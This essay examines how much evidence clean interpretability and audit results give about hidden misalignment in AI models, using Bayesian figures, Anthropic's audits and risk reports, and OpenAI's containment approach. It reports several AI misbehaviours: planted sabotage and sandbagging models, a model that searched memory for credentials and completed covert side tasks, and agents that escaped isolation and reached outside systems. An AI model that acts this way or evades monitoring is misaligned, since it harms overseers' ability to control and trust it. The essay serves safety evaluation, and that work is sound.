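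A fall from 10% to 7.7% fits the view of Anthropic's researchers, who wrote in 2025 that a clean result from their attribution graphs would justify only a "very modest update". The 25% in the example is not a measured detection rate, though. The graphs gave insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, which is different from raising an alarm about a quarter of the problems present.

False alarms further weaken a clean result as evidence of safety. If a method also flags 20% of healthy models, fewer clean results come from healthy models, and the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 7.7% to 9.4%. A method that flags healthy and dangerous models at the same rate provides no evidence either way, however many dangerous ones it catches.

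### A detection rate from the wrong cases

Suppose a team plants problems in a set of test models, and its method catches 90% of them. The team then examines a new model, finds nothing, and reports that the probability of a problem has fallen from 10% to 1.1%. If the planted problems were easy to find and the method would catch only 25% of dangerous ones, the correct probability is 7.7%, seven times as high. The team can't discover this mistake by examining the new model, because a clean result looks the same either way. Any selection that favours easy cases, from the choice of task to the decision to publish, can inflate the detection rate the team relies on.

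For a null result to lower the probability from 10% to below 1%, the method needs a sensitivity of more than about 91%. That is hard to demonstrate, because the method would have to detect the problem in all 32 of 32 independent trials before the team could be 95% confident that its sensitivity exceeded 91%, and the trials would have to resemble the dangerous case.

Audit success rates are not values of s either. The NLA auditors' 12% to 15% counts only those who showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. An auditor who reported only that the model was strangely enthusiastic about chocolate would have lost, but in practice that report might have delayed a release, so s could be higher than the success rate. It could also be lower, because players in an auditing game know there is something to find, and planted objectives are probably easier to detect than natural ones.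 AuditBench has the further problem that every target had a hidden behaviour, so an auditor who suspected every model would never have been wrong.

To estimate s, researchers would need to fix a rule for raising an alarm and apply it to both healthy and misaligned models without knowing which was which. Some of Anthropic's exercises come closer to this, although they tested whole audits, not interpretability alone. In one, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Catching three out of three is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, and nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage.

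In another exercise, an automated audit caught 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was holding back effort on research, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability. A third exercise shows why the healthy comparison models matter. Reviewers found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but also milder concerning behaviour in all four comparison models. Whether those four findings count as false alarms depends on how serious a behaviour must be for the reviewers to flag it.

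### Could the methods become reliable enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025), where he hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The usual argument is that a deceptive model can write whatever its testers want to read, but faking the computation that produces the words seems much harder. Companies also train models heavily to give friendly-sounding answers and put much less direct pressure on their activations. If this is right, s could eventually become high even for problems that never show in a model's behaviour during tests.

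Nanda once shared this view but has argued since 2025 that interpretability won't reach high reliability without a breakthrough. He accepts that behavioural tests are deeply flawed, but thinks interpretability is equally so. Its tools reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the dangerous part of a computation could be in what they miss. Nobody knows how much of a network a person would have to understand to rule out deception, and understanding 99% may not be enough.

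In principle, someone who understood 99.9% of a network could run only that part and discard the rest. Present tools are far from making this possible. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed about a fifth of what the model's MLPs did. A reconstruction can also carry information that its labels don't cover, so even a nearly perfect copy might contain something that nobody has understood.

Nanda concludes that interpretability should be kept as one of several imperfect safeguards, where it is valuable because it may fail in different cases from the others. Combining methods does help, but only to a point. Suppose two methods each have a sensitivity of 25% and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of problems, so two clean results lower the probability of a problem from 10% to 5.9%. Getting below 1% would take clean results from nine such methods. If all nine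 miss the same problems, the other eight add nothing to the first, and methods that read the same activations from the same layer may well miss the same problems.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the whole mechanistic programme. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A large model fills terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave most of it out. They argue that it leaves out the long tail of unusual cases, where risks often arise. They also point to the programme's poor record. For example, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences.

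Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is strong against safety cases that depend on a short explanation. It is weaker against methods that only have to raise an alarm, since a probe can do that without explaining the network. They object to tracing mechanisms rather than to studying a network's internals, and they favour representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. Their judgement that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh now, because researchers have used NLA readings to find the faulty training data that made a Claude model answer an English message in Russian.

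Google DeepMind has taken a more pragmatic approach, judging methods by how much they help on concrete tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that in March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Samuel Marks, who ran the 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, likewise wants researchers to show that interpretability can beat the best ordinary methods. On the model from his game, a simple search of the training data was enough to find the problem. Interpretability is more likely to beat ordinary methods where the training data don't reveal the problem, or where a model behaves the same in every available test whether or not it has the problem.

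This approach helps a safety case because it produces numbers. A score on a concrete task can at least serve as an estimate of s for similar problems. But the task stands in for a dangerous case that nobody has an example of, so the difficulty of borrowing a rate applies here too. Barez and colleagues list how well such proxies match the real case among the field's open problems.

### How Anthropic uses clean results

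Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them alone. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that this would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It doesn't think the investigation would have caught goals active only in contexts the researchers didn't study.

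Sensitivity therefore depends on how often a dangerous computation runs, as well as on how hard it is to read. Suppose that researchers examine n independent contexts, that the computation is active in a share q of them, and that the method notices it with probability d when it is active. Then

s = 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

In a hypothetical test of 50 contexts, if a goal is active half the time and the method detects it in only 10% of the contexts where it is active, s is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the goal is active in one context in a thousand and the method always detects it when active, s is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 5%. How often a goal is active can therefore matter more than how reliably the method detects it. The rare goal might be a very simple computation, like the sleeper agents' date trigger, so this weakness has little to do with the number of steps.

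Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which an alignment audit missed a harmful behaviour. Anthropic had trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Monitoring of the model's actions did detect the behaviour, and Anthropic's training monitors detected the data that had taught it. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its general view that an audit may not find behaviour that rarely or never occurs during it.

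Anthropic's later reports make different claims about common and rare problems. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. This second claim can be true even if such misalignment exists, so it doesn't require a method that would have found it.

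The claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker judgements. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely", while experience with deliberately adversarial training and the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could make the assessment misleading, and if it also behaved well whenever it might get caught, it could make the record of earlier models misleading too. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that the model might have stronger covert abilities and more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes.

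Besides looking for bad goals, the assessment uses interpretability to check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, then rerun the behavioural tests. With Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model wasn't merely behaving well for the test. However, it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that was doing so, and it relies more on records of real use inside the company.

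Anthropic also tries to reduce how much needs to be shown with interpretability. Since a model can take only a limited number of unwritten steps, Anthropic expects that Opus 4.6 isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a subject that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. The model would then have to write out long plans, where monitors can look for them, and the methods for reading activations would mainly have to catch short computations. This would suit those methods, but it depends on the model continuing to write its reasoning honestly. With Mythos Preview, a technical error let the content of the written reasoning affect rewards in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to leave things out. Mythos Preview was also the first Claude model to sometimes complete secret side tasks undetected while writing long reasoning.

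Anthropic's overall risk ratings have risen over the past year. The first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk very low but not fully negligible. The rating for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low, and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) kept that rating. Anthropic attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. These incidents thus affected the rating more than what researchers had or hadn't found in the activations. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, presents alignment risk as an update to these earlier assessments, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable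 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's own approach in November 2026. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of defence. OpenAI trains models to behave as intended, isolates them from files and networks, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

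During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone is enough yet to prevent harm. A blocked network connection stops a model whether its goals are good or bad, so the argument for isolation doesn't require an estimate of s for a hidden goal. But isolation can fail in its own ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

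Once staff and customers use a model for real work, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, on classifiers and on monitoring. During training and before release, it tests how easy each model is to monitor. A model that intends to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor if it writes this in its reasoning. A safety case that relies on a monitor that reads text needs evidence of the monitor's sensitivity, just as one that relies on interpretability does.

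### What a positive finding can do

A method with low sensitivity can still provide strong evidence when it does find something. If f is the probability of a false alarm on a healthy model, then after an alarm

probability of a problem = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

With p at 10%, s at 25% and f at 1%, an alarm raises the probability to 74%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 7.8%. If f is 10%, an alarm raises the probability to just 22%. A developer who wants useful alarms therefore needs to know how often the method flags healthy models, which researchers can measure without examples of real scheming.

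A positive finding also gives people something to check. They can suppress the suspicious feature, look for its source in the training data, or search for an input that makes the model act on it. After a clean result, they can only look harder. The checks matter because others may not accept an alarm based only on activations, and a developer may be reluctant to cancel a release over a list of words.

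The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows what such evidence can add. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the model's system card, reports that the model searched other programs' memory for passwords and keys.

For these episodes, Anthropic's researchers found internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. The actions were already visible in the records, but the features suggested that the model was doing more than making mistakes, which would require a different remedy.

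Anthropic released the model despite that finding, but only to a small set of customers. Anthropic says that all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, from before some of its most effective training changes. A positive finding can thus lead a developer to retrain a model instead of cancelling it. The developer then has to test the new version, and a clean result is ambiguous because the training may have removed the problem or only the sign of it.

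Behavioural evidence has led a developer to halt work on its models. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents got round its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An alarm based on a model's activations could justify the same response if researchers had confirmed it and knew how rarely the method was wrong.

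### False confidence

Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic interpretability can itself create false confidence when it gives researchers a partial or incorrect understanding, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For example, an explanation could be partial because researchers overlooked backup heads, or incorrect because a transcoder merged steps.

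A clean result can increase the risk if a developer relaxes other safeguards because of it. Suppose again that p is 10%, and that a monitor would stop 80% of the harm from a misaligned model. Before the test, the remaining risk is 10% × 20% = 2%. The developer then gets a clean result, assumes the test has a sensitivity of 90%, concludes that the risk is down to 1.1%, and switches the monitor off to save money. If the true sensitivity is 25%, the risk is now 7.7%, nearly four times what it was before the test. If the developer had kept the monitor on, the risk would have fallen to 1.5%.

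A safety case can guard against this by stating what the researchers did and how well the same procedure has worked before. For example, three researchers might report that they spent two weeks on 200 transcripts of coding work and found nothing, using a procedure that had caught 12 of 20 planted problems of a similar kind and flagged 1 of 20 healthy models. With those invented figures, a 10% probability of such a problem would fall to about 4.5%. The statement would cover only coding work and would give a critic the numbers needed to dispute the conclusion.
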